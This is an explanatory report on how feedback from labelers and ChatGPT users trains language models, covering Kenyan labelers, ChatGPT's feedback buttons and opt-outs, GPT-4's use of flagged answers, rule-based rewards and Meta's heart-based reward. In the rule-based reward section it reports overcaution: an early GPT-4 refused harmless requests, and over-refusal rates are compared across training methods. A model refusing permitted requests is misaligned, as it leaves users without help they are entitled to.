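The best-known reporting on pay concerns a different job. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME magazine investigation (Perrigo, 2023), described work that OpenAI gave to Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages, some of which graphically described child abuse, murder and torture. About three dozen workers marked whether each passage contained sexual abuse, hate speech or violence.

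These labels trained a toxicity filter, a program that recognises such text. OpenAI confirmed that it built the filter into ChatGPT, where it could block an answer before the user saw it, and that the work also helped remove toxic text from training data. The Sama workers were not comparing answers, and their labels were separate from the comparisons that trained InstructGPT's reward model.

Sama and its workers disagree about the conditions:

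| | Workers and documents seen by TIME | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Sama said this rate also had to cover its buildings, equipment and supervisors. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

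In July 2023, former moderators asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama for exploitation and underpayment (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). Some said they now had post-traumatic stress disorder. OpenAI acknowledged to ITWeb Africa that theirs had been "challenging work" (*OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*).

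## How ChatGPT collects feedback from its users

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, it gave every user buttons for judging the answers. Getting this feedback was a stated purpose of the release. The customers whose prompts helped to train InstructGPT had never judged its answers for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the model that ChatGPT launched with had learned from trainers' rankings rather than users' reactions.

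### Trainers on both sides of the conversation

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and described the same three training steps, applied to a model from its GPT-3.5 series with different data. For the demonstrations, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them compose replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. It did not describe the format, but the obvious way is to treat each instruction as a user's opening message and each labeler's answer as the assistant's reply. The InstructGPT data presumably included some API customers' prompts.

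To collect the comparisons, OpenAI had trainers chat with the model. It then picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. The prompt for each ranking was the whole conversation up to that message, so the reward model could learn to score later replies as well as opening ones. OpenAI then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

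A trainer who writes both the user's and the assistant's messages knows what the user wants, whereas an InstructGPT labeler had to guess it from a stranger's prompt. But the trainer has to invent the user, and may know things that the model does not. OpenAI gave this difference in knowledge as one reason why ChatGPT sometimes made things up. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, so training it to imitate a better-informed person can teach it to answer when it should admit ignorance.

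Some of the trainers' preferences showed in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and blamed over-optimisation and trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. ChatGPT also kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. Jan Leike, one of four ChatGPT makers interviewed in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023, MIT Technology Review), said that nobody had put this line in explicitly, but the raters had ranked it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said in the same article that the raters had a list of criteria, such as truthfulness, but had also begun to favour what they considered good practice, like not pretending to be something you're not.

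Agarwal described the release as a "research preview" that would help fix flaws through feedback from the public. OpenAI had already collected feedback from trusted users in a private test, but did not list it among the training data. The public release was much larger, with a million users signing up in the first five days, according to the programmer Willison (2025).

### What each channel records

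A user's copy of the welcome screen, in Scrapbox's *ChatGPT*, shows how plainly OpenAI asked. The screen gave external feedback as the goal of the preview and invited users to report whether a response was good or unhelpful. Since then OpenAI has used several channels, which produce quite different data:

| Channel | What it records | Kind of judgement | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | One answer is good or bad, sometimes with a comment | Absolute rating | The user |
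| Question after a regenerated answer | The new answer is better, worse or the same | Comparison | ChatGPT asks, once the user has requested another answer |
| Two answers side by side | The answer the user prefers | Comparison | ChatGPT asks |
| Report on the content filter | The filter flagged something harmless or missed something harmful | Correction of a separate program | The user |
| Feedback Contest, December 2022 | A written account of a problem | Free text | OpenAI invites entries, with a prize |

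*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documented ChatGPT's feedback interface in May 2023 and again a year later. At first, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down opened a box for a written comment, with checkboxes based on the idea that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. By May 2024, a thumbs-down opened a list of ready-made complaints instead of the comment box, and ChatGPT had begun showing some users two answers to choose between.

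A thumbs rating depends on the user's standards as well as on the answer. In a simple model, each user has a threshold t, and the chance of a thumbs-up for an answer that scores r is

P(thumbs-up) = σ(r − t)

where σ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities for InstructGPT. Suppose an answer scores 1. An easily pleased user with a threshold of 0 gives it a thumbs-up 73 percent of the time, and a demanding user with a threshold of 2 does so 27 percent of the time. Now show both users a second answer that scores 0. The threshold drops out of the comparison:

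P(first preferred) = σ((1 − t) − (0 − t)) = σ(1)

Both users pick the first answer 73 percent of the time. In 2019, OpenAI's labelers differed in the same way on a ten-point scale.

Comparisons also lose information, because a choice between two wrong answers looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent ones. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of having to choose between two answers that were both wrong, or that differed only in a capital letter. A thumbs-down on each wrong answer would have recorded that both had failed.

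ChatGPT users are asked to compare a regenerated answer with the one it replaced. They often ask for a new answer because they dislike the old one, so these pairs are not a fair sample of ChatGPT's work. Ibrahim, in *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, also described being asked to compare a second reply with a first that had never appeared because the connection failed. The options were better, worse and the same, and Ibrahim suggested adding one for an error.

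Whether the user volunteers a judgement or OpenAI asks for one also matters. Volunteered ratings come from people who remember the thumbs buttons and care enough to press them, so a missing rating doesn't mean the answer was average. When OpenAI asks, it can choose which conversations to sample, but it can't make people answer carefully. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, another forum post, objects to unpaid testing and says its writer deleted the chat whenever the question appeared. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* comes from a user who wanted to help, but complained that long answers were cramped into narrow boxes and asked for room to explain a choice. These posts come from a few annoyed users, so they can't show how common the problem is.

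According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began testing a daily message limit on 15 December 2022, and for a time users in the test could extend their access by giving feedback. This gave them a reason to submit feedback regardless of what they thought of the answer. OpenAI's summarisation researchers had paid labelers by the hour in 2020 to avoid a similar incentive.

Reports about the content filter concern a separate program from the language model. At launch, OpenAI used its Moderation API to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content, and expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. A report that the filter blocked a harmless answer is useful for correcting the filter, but provides little information about the quality of the answer.

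### Five hundred dollars for a good complaint

OpenAI also collected written feedback through a contest that ran from 30 November to 31 December 2022. Under the rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), registered users aged 18 or over could enter by describing problematic outputs in a form linked from ChatGPT. Up to twenty people would each win $500 in credits for OpenAI's API, for a total of at most $10,000. The credits were worth most to people who built software with OpenAI's models. The idea came partly from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws.

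Three OpenAI employees were to judge the entries in January 2023, giving equal weight to three questions:

- Did the entry help OpenAI understand harms that could arise in ordinary use, without anyone trying to provoke them?
- Did it raise a new risk, suggest a new remedy or otherwise improve OpenAI's understanding of the system?
- Did it point to new ways for OpenAI to gather feedback from a larger set of stakeholders?

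The contest's last question invited users to criticise the feedback process itself, which they can't do by giving a thumbs up or down or choosing between answers. But residents of several places, including Brazil, Italy, Vietnam and Quebec, could not enter, and entrants gave OpenAI a permanent right to use their submissions for its business.

### Consent and the opt-out

For InstructGPT, OpenAI had avoided prompts from customers' finished products because consent was harder to get there. ChatGPT was OpenAI's own finished product, and the public used it directly. Its welcome screen told users that AI trainers might review their conversations and asked them not to share sensitive information.

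OpenAI has changed how users opt out of having their conversations used for training several times. Early in 2023 users had to submit a form, which the law firm Proskauer says it recommended to worried organisations (*OpenAI eases procedure to opt out of inputs being used for training*, 2023). On 25 April 2023 OpenAI added a switch to ChatGPT's settings (*New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*). Turning it off kept new conversations out of training but also removed them from the user's history. OpenAI still held them for 30 days in case it needed to check them for abuse.

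The "Chat History & Training" switch made users give up their chat history if they wanted to keep their conversations out of training. They could avoid this by sending OpenAI a separate request, but the option was hard to find, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* (2024). On 30 April 2024 OpenAI separated the two choices, so that users could keep their history and still refuse training. It also renamed the setting "Improve the model for everyone", which BGR pointed out encourages people to leave it on.

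The setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations is still on by default for personal accounts. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, updated in November 2026, explains how to turn it off and lists separate controls for voice conversations and for the coding tool Codex. Even when the setting is off, OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work. OpenAI does not train on content from business, enterprise and education accounts or from the API unless the customer agrees. API customers can share data by leaving feedback in the Playground, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

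If a user who has opted out of training gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback", though the button does not suggest this. If the user spends an hour asking about a medical problem, then asks for a recipe in the same conversation and gives it a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the medical questions too.

A reward model scores a reply based partly on the messages before it, since a reply such as "yes, twice a day" can't be judged without the question. This would justify using the earlier messages along with the rated answer, but hardly the later ones. OpenAI gives the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons only as an example of feedback, so it is unclear whether an opted-out user who chooses between two answers also releases the conversation for training.

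It is also unclear when this rule began. In a copy of the article on its main website, dated 13 March 2026, OpenAI explains the opt-out but does not mention the exception for feedback. The help-centre version includes the exception but not the date it took effect. The rule may be newer than the March copy, or that copy may have been incomplete.

Opting out applies to new conversations, so it does not undo earlier training. Permission to train on a conversation does not mean that OpenAI trained on it. OpenAI states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, but these articles do not identify which conversations the company used, or whether a given one supplied a prompt, an example to imitate or a judgement for a reward model.

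### Who presses the buttons

Cooper and Zafiroglu could find no public figures on how many ChatGPT users leave feedback or who they are, so they ran a survey in May 2023. They recruited through social media, forums for ChatGPT users and programmers, and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The 526 respondents reported using these channels:

| Channel | Had used it | Used it at least about half the times they used ChatGPT |
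|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | 76.0% | 53.3% |
| Question after a regenerated answer | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Written comment | 29.0% | 26.4% |

The right-hand column covers only people who had used that channel. These figures don't show how common feedback is among all ChatGPT users. On Prolific, the researchers asked about feedback in a screening survey before inviting people to the main one, and all the answers rely on memory. The table is better evidence of how effort affects feedback, since even among people willing to leave it, far fewer had written a comment than had clicked thumbs up or down.

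Logs from another chatbot suggest that ratings are much rarer in practice. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for Google's programmers, over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent, and left at least one rating in 2 percent of their conversations. Programmers at work may behave differently from people using ChatGPT at home, but even at that rate, a very large product can collect plenty of ratings. About six million ChatGPT answers would produce 33,000 ratings, as many as there were ranked prompts for InstructGPT's reward model.

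That minority may not resemble other users. More than three quarters of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents were under 35, 63 percent were men, and 41 percent had used AI or data science tools in some depth before ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely than others to have rated an answer thumbs up or down, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written a comment, though both associations were weak. Even without these associations, heavy users would have more influence on the feedback, because someone who sends a hundred messages a week has twenty times as many chances to rate an answer as someone who sends five. OpenAI had limited a similar imbalance in InstructGPT's data by capping the number of prompts from each user.

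About a third of the 78 respondents who had not used any of the three channels said this was because they hadn't noticed the buttons.

### What the buttons cannot express

Cooper and Zafiroglu analysed the interface by its affordances, meaning the actions that a design makes easy, difficult or impossible. Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down is easy, and 95 percent of users who had tried the feedback channels found them easy to use. But a user can't revise a judgement after learning that a convincing answer was false. Asking the same question again doesn't help much, because ChatGPT will probably write a different answer. A group also can't discuss an answer and submit a shared view.

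Only users can give feedback through ChatGPT's interface, because every channel in it starts with a prompt. For example, a teacher who has never opened ChatGPT may object to pupils handing in essays written with it. The essays may be excellent answers to the pupils' requests, and the pupils may well have given them a thumbs-up. The teacher can't express the objection by rating an answer, because it is to the pupils' use of ChatGPT rather than to any particular answer.

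Few people raised objections of that kind, even in the open comment box. The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of ChatGPT, report a fault or suggest a feature. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives, although OpenAI had specifically asked for feedback on harms. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design of the feedback channels led people to focus on performance. Their survey can't establish this, because everybody used the same interface. People may also get wrong or unhelpful answers far more often than harmful ones, and the many AI enthusiasts in the sample would probably care about performance under any design.

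They also say that the ways to give feedback narrowed from the contest's free-text form to comment boxes and then to buttons. They argue that OpenAI moved from the feedback it had first wanted to the feedback it could easily process. The change to the thumbs-down screen fits this account. The end of the contest is weaker evidence, since OpenAI had planned from the start to run it for only a month.

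Complaints could also reach OpenAI without a thumbs rating, if someone there noticed them. Heaven's interviews show that some discussions on forums and social media affected ChatGPT's development, though Cooper and Zafiroglu found it unclear whether any did. Agarwal said that in the weeks after launch the team went through the worst examples people had found and discussed how to fix them. Leike said that some had gone viral on Twitter, while other people contacted OpenAI quietly. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, admitted he had underestimated how much people would care about ChatGPT's politics, and thought that better decisions about training data might have reduced the problem.

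Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to discuss what language models should be used for, including with people who don't use them, rather than get more people to press the same feedback buttons. They propose workshops in fields such as education, health care and journalism, but acknowledge that it would be hard to pay for such work over time and to turn its conclusions into changes in a model. Workshops produce arguments rather than the thousands of judgements in one format that a reward model needs. Those arguments are better suited to deciding what labelers' instructions should contain, or whether to offer a product for some purpose at all.

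## How flagged ChatGPT answers entered GPT-4's training

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about fifteen weeks after it opened ChatGPT to the public. The company wrote on its product page, *GPT-4* (2023), that it had improved the model with more human feedback, "including feedback submitted by ChatGPT users". OpenAI did not explain there what the feedback was or how the company had used it.

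OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) partly explains how flagged ChatGPT answers entered GPT-4's training. The explanation is in the system card, a long document on the model's risks at the back of the report. In the main part, OpenAI withheld the model's size, how the dataset was built and the training method, citing competition and safety. The credits list a "data flywheel lead", but OpenAI did not describe the job. A data flywheel is a cycle in which people's use of a product supplies data that improves it.

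According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's public release. This presumably refers to pretraining, since OpenAI spent the following months fine-tuning the model. Users' flags could therefore have affected only the fine-tuning.

### From a flag to a comparison

OpenAI used the flags to try to reduce what it called open-domain hallucinations, in which a model confidently states something false about the world. (In a closed-domain hallucination, a model adds to material it was supposed to stick to, such as an article it is summarising.) In its one sentence on how the flags entered training, OpenAI said it collected ChatGPT data that users had flagged as not factual, and collected "additional labeled comparison data" to train its reward models.

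Suppose a user asks ChatGPT when the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, opened. ChatGPT answers 1882, the year construction began. The bridge opened in 1890, so the user flags the answer as untrue. The table follows this example through training.

| Step | Documented | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The user flags "1882" | Users flagged answers as not factual | The user probably did this with the thumbs-down button and its checkboxes |
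| OpenAI takes the conversation | It collected flagged data | How it chose among the flags |
| A model writes other answers | Nothing | It probably answered the same question several times, as for InstructGPT |
| A labeler compares the answers | OpenAI collected labeled comparisons | The labeler looked up the date and ranked "1890" above "1882" |
| The reward model learns from the ranking | The comparisons trained the reward model | The loss was probably the one used for InstructGPT |
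| GPT-4 learns from the reward model | PPO trained GPT-4 on the reward model's scores | How much this changed its answers about dates |

The link between the flagged answers and the labelers' comparisons is a natural inference, but OpenAI did not state that labelers compared answers to the same questions that had produced the flagged answers.

On this reading, a thumbs-down directs a labeler to an answer that probably contains a mistake, and is never itself used as a reward. This is useful because labelers can miss mistakes. OpenAI wrote in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that ChatGPT's errors were becoming subtler and harder for trainers to spot, which it called a fundamental limitation of RLHF. Its remedy was CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of ChatGPT's code for trainers to read. People who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60 percent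 of the time. A user's flag is less precise, since it may not identify the mistake, but the user may know more about the subject than the labeler does.

The labeler can also overrule the user. Suppose ChatGPT correctly says the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, but a user flags the answer because they are thinking of the neighbouring Forth Road Bridge, which opened in 1964. A labeler who checks the date will still rank 1890 first, so the mistaken flag only wastes a few minutes' work. A labeler who trusts the flag or doesn't check may rank a wrong answer first. OpenAI has not disclosed whether labelers knew which answers users had flagged.

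Flags also miss the falsehoods that users believe. If the user had accepted 1882, OpenAI would have had no flag to collect.

### Grading answers against a rubric

OpenAI needed users' prompts, but not their reactions, for its work on refusals. After ordinary RLHF, an early version of GPT-4 still gave advice on committing crimes and refused harmless requests. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, it replied that it could not help people obtain harmful products. OpenAI blamed such behaviour partly on giving labelers instructions that were not detailed enough.

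OpenAI's remedy was the rule-based reward model, a copy of GPT-4 that grades an answer against a written rubric. Most of the prompts came from production traffic, "with consent from users". OpenAI did not explain whether "consent" meant anything more than that users had not sent in the opt-out form.

OpenAI's moderation software, GPT-4 and human reviewers sorted the prompts into content categories. The company added prompts from people it had asked to attack the model, from other datasets and from its own models. It also had models rewrite forbidden requests as harmless ones that were as similar as possible, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell the two apart.

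During PPO, the grader classified GPT-4's answers. A rubric that OpenAI published tells the grader to check whether an answer is a refusal, whether it gives reasons and whether it contains harmful content, and then to assign a letter. An A means the answer only apologizes and says it can't comply. Other letters cover refusals with reasons, several kinds of harmful content, and harmless answers that aren't refusals. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing prompts that requested harmful content and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

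This grade has to be combined with the score from a reward model, which may favor a different answer. For GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed only that it rewrote some conflicting comparisons and calculated how much weight the grade needed to override the reward model's unwanted preferences. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives the calculation for a later version of the method. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the approach since GPT-4's launch, but the original calculation may have differed in detail.

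In the 2024 version, the grader estimates the probability that each of a series of simple statements about the answer is true, for example that it contains judgmental language. The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_RM(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

R_RM is the learned reward model's score. Each φᵢ is a number from the grader, usually such a probability, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the only statements that matter are that the answer is judgmental (weight −1) and that it complies (weight −3). The numbers here are invented.

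| Answer | Reward model | Judgmental | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Instructions | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |

The reward model alone ranks the instructions first because it was trained on judgments of helpfulness. Adding the grades moves the polite refusal to first place and the instructions to last.

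To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts and minimised

loss = average of max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

over pairs of answers to the same prompt. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least 1. In the example, the polite refusal already leads both others by more than that. The lecture leads the instructions by only 0.4, so that pair adds 0.6. Changing the weight for complying from −3 to −3.6 lowers the instructions to −1.6 and removes the loss. There are only about twenty weights for each kind of response, so a laptop can fit them in minutes.

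Mu and colleagues compared three large models. The first was trained only on data about helpfulness, the second was also trained on people's safety ratings, and the third used rule-based rewards instead of those ratings. Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model each came from.

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
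| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With people's safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on people's ratings was the safest, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. The rubric gave a better balance between safety and unnecessary refusals. It also let researchers correct a rule directly instead of collecting new labels. In one experiment, some annotators had favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

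The method depends on a capable grader. On a hand-labeled test set, the largest grader judged 94 percent of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 44 percent. Someone must also decide the rules beforehand. The model practises on situations drawn from users' prompts, but OpenAI's rubric determines what counts as a good response.

### Users' prompts as a test

OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and the API. For each prompt, labelers saw one answer from each of two models, in random order and without knowing which model had written which, and judged them by what the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 percent of prompts, and to that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model, on 61.1 percent. The main report includes only the 70.2 percent figure, while the system card includes both.

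If the 5,214 prompts were independent, chance would shift the result by only about a percentage point in either direction. The larger uncertainty, as in the InstructGPT tests, is whether labelers correctly guessed what users had wanted. According to the main report, OpenAI filtered out sensitive prompts, so the result is weak evidence about the kinds of request it had built the rubrics for.

OpenAI also used flagged answers to test new models. It reviewed the answers, established the correct facts where possible, and used those facts to assess what the new models wrote. For the Forth Bridge, someone would record 1890 as the opening date and check GPT-4's answer against it.

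GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests that OpenAI had designed to be difficult. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, describes the same gain as 40 percent. Both figures are correct if the score rose from about 48 percent to about 67 percent.

How much of this gain came from users' flags is unknown. GPT-4 was a different pretrained model, and its fine-tuning also included new demonstrations and other kinds of comparisons. The gain in avoiding closed-domain hallucinations was even larger, at 29 points, although OpenAI's method for reducing them used no flags. GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in an answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the result, repeating this up to five times. If the final check found no hallucinations, OpenAI used the original and the rewrite as a comparison to train the reward model. A reward model trained on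 such pairs might also score open-domain answers more accurately.

Results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, give some evidence that fine-tuning mattered. The pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and it improved greatly after RLHF. But this doesn't separate the effect of the flags from that of the rest of the fine-tuning, and OpenAI did not check whether the fine-tuning data contained TruthfulQA questions. Measuring the flags' contribution would have required training a second GPT-4 without the comparisons they led to, and OpenAI reported no such experiment.

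Before fine-tuning, GPT-4's confidence in an answer to a multiple-choice question generally matched its chance of being right. Fine-tuning made the match significantly worse.

### Four uses of user feedback

The data that a company collects from users can enter its work in four ways, which differ in who judges the model's answers.

| Use | What the user supplies | Who judges the answers |
|---|---|---|
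| Pointing labelers to errors | A flag on an answer | A labeler |
| Supplying prompts | A question or request | A labeler, or a model with a rubric |
| Informing release decisions | A prompt for a test, or a reaction to a trial version | Labelers, automatic graders or users, with staff making the decision |
| Serving as the reward | A rating or a choice | The user, usually through a model that predicts such reactions |

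OpenAI reported that it used users' flags to improve comparisons for GPT-4 and used their prompts in training and testing. It did not say whether a poor result on those prompts would have delayed the release. It also did not report using ratings directly as a reward, which it later acknowledged doing for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

The user who confused the two Forth bridges gave a correct answer a thumbs-down. A labeler can check the date and correct this mistake if the flag only marks a possible error. But if the thumbs-down is itself the reward, it counts against the correct answer, and only other users' ratings can outweigh it. Combining it with other rewards may reduce its effect, though no one would have checked the date.

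### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's recent statements about training are broader than its 2023 sentence about flags. Its system card *GPT-5* lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* uses the same wording for two later models. That wording could cover a prompt, a rating, a whole conversation or a labeler's example answer.

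European rules now require AI companies to disclose whether they trained a model on users' interactions with any of their products, which products these were, and whether the data were text, images, audio or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked "yes" for interactions with its other products and for all four types of data. It wrote that it "may use" interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. It gave the same answers in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). Neither summary gives the amount of user data or describes how the data were used in training.

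OpenAI has disclosed more about testing. Its GPT-5 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows major false claims in 4.8 percent of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model, compared with 22.0 percent for the earlier model o3. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18 percent less likely to contain any error, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

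Flagged prompts are useful for testing whether a company has fixed known failures, but they can make a new model look better than it is. If most of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.2 or closely related models, the test consists mostly of questions that those models answered poorly. A new model that was no more accurate overall, but failed on different questions, would probably score better. OpenAI did not say which models produced the flagged answers. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives a related warning about another test set, whose error rates do not represent average traffic because the set concentrates on cases that existing models had handled poorly.

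OpenAI has not published how many flags it collected for GPT-4, how many led to comparisons, or whether it kept the flagged answers used for testing separate from those used for training. The training summaries for its 2026 models do not specify whether labelers still work from users' flags, how many prompts come from users, or whether any ratings serve as a reward.

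## Training a reward model on clicks and replies

OpenAI has not published how it turned ChatGPT users' ratings into a reward. Meta, which runs the Meta AI chatbot and a service for chatting with AI characters, has described two of its own attempts in some detail. University researchers have tried related methods on public conversation logs.

### A rating with nothing to compare

The Bradley-Terry loss used for InstructGPT needs two answers to the same prompt, because it depends only on the difference between their scores. A thumbs rating covers only one answer. A company could pair a liked answer with a disliked one from another user's conversation, but the reward model might learn the wrong thing. If one user likes a birthday poem and another dislikes an explanation of a tax form, the model could fit this pair perfectly by scoring poems above tax explanations, without learning what makes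 either one good.

One remedy is a classifier that predicts whether a single answer will get a click. If r(x, y) is the network's output for answer y in conversation x, the predicted probability of a click is σ(r(x, y)). Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as for comparisons, but the label is 1 for a click and 0 for no click instead of a person's choice. The classifier can score several answers to the same prompt, so it can serve as a reward model.

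In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how much accuracy is lost by training on single answers instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's published comparisons of helpfulness, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the crowdworker had chosen it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these answers was only about 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a reward model trained on the full pairs. But the test was easier than learning from real clicks, which are more common on some topics than on others. Because the researchers kept answers at random, every prompt was equally likely to come with a 1 or a 0, so the topic didn't help predict the label.

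The other remedy trains the policy directly on single ratings, with no reward model in between. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for this. To see what a single rating lacks, take the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, but not when there is only one answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, uses this cancellation to train a policy on pairs of answers without a reward model.

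KTO measures the answer against a reference point instead. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from such a point. Let ℓ be log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ], the log-ratio from the KL penalty, and let z be the KL divergence between the policy and the original model. The losses are

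- for a liked answer: λ_D [ 1 − σ(β(ℓ − z)) ]
- for a disliked answer: λ_U [ 1 − σ(β(z − ℓ)) ]

The weights λ_D and λ_U are normally 1. If β is 0.5, z is 2, and the policy is about 55 times as likely as the original model to write the answer, then ℓ is 4 and σ(β(ℓ − z)) is σ(1), or 0.73. A thumbs-up then gives a loss of 0.27 and a thumbs-down a loss of 0.73. Computing z exactly would be slow, so the researchers estimated it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

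The loss flattens out when ℓ is far above or below z, so a liked answer to which the policy assigns an extremely low probability has little effect on training. This helps if the user pressed the wrong button, but does harm if the answer was good and merely hard to learn.

On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 percent of the liked answers and raised λ_D to about 13 to compensate, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the data. This result matters for products whose users complain more than they praise. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, and KTO's answers beat reference answers 63 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for DPO, a gap within the margin of error.

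The researchers derived all of these ratings from existing comparisons between answers, not from a product. They labeled the preferred answer in each pair as liked and the other as disliked, which they called a naive assumption. The rejected answer may have been good but paired with a better one.

### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs ratings because hearts best predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. When the share of messages a user gave a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of the user staying were 8 percent higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. The analysis controlled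 for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

The researchers trained a classifier, P[Love], to predict whether a user would give a message a heart. They used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, and raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 percent. They labeled every message without a heart 0, so a missing heart counted against an answer even though most satisfied users presumably never press it.

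The extra hearts give the classifier more to learn from, but they also inflate its probabilities. The correction follows from Bayes' rule and is easiest in odds, the probability of a heart divided by the probability of no heart:

- Training data: 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111
- Real traffic: 0.001 / 0.999 = 0.001001

The first is 111 times the second. If the sample is representative both of messages with hearts and of messages without them, the extra hearts multiply the odds for every message by 111, and dividing by 111 corrects this.

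| Classifier's output | Odds | Odds divided by 111 | Chance of a heart in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.0010 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0090 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.081 | 7.5% |

An output of 50 percent therefore means a chance of about 0.9 percent. Dividing every answer's odds by the same number doesn't change their ranking, so a program that only picks the highest-scoring answer needs no correction. But when the output rises from 50 to 90 percent, which is less than a doubling, the chance in real traffic rises more than eightfold. This difference matters to anyone who forecasts the number of hearts or adds the probability to another reward.

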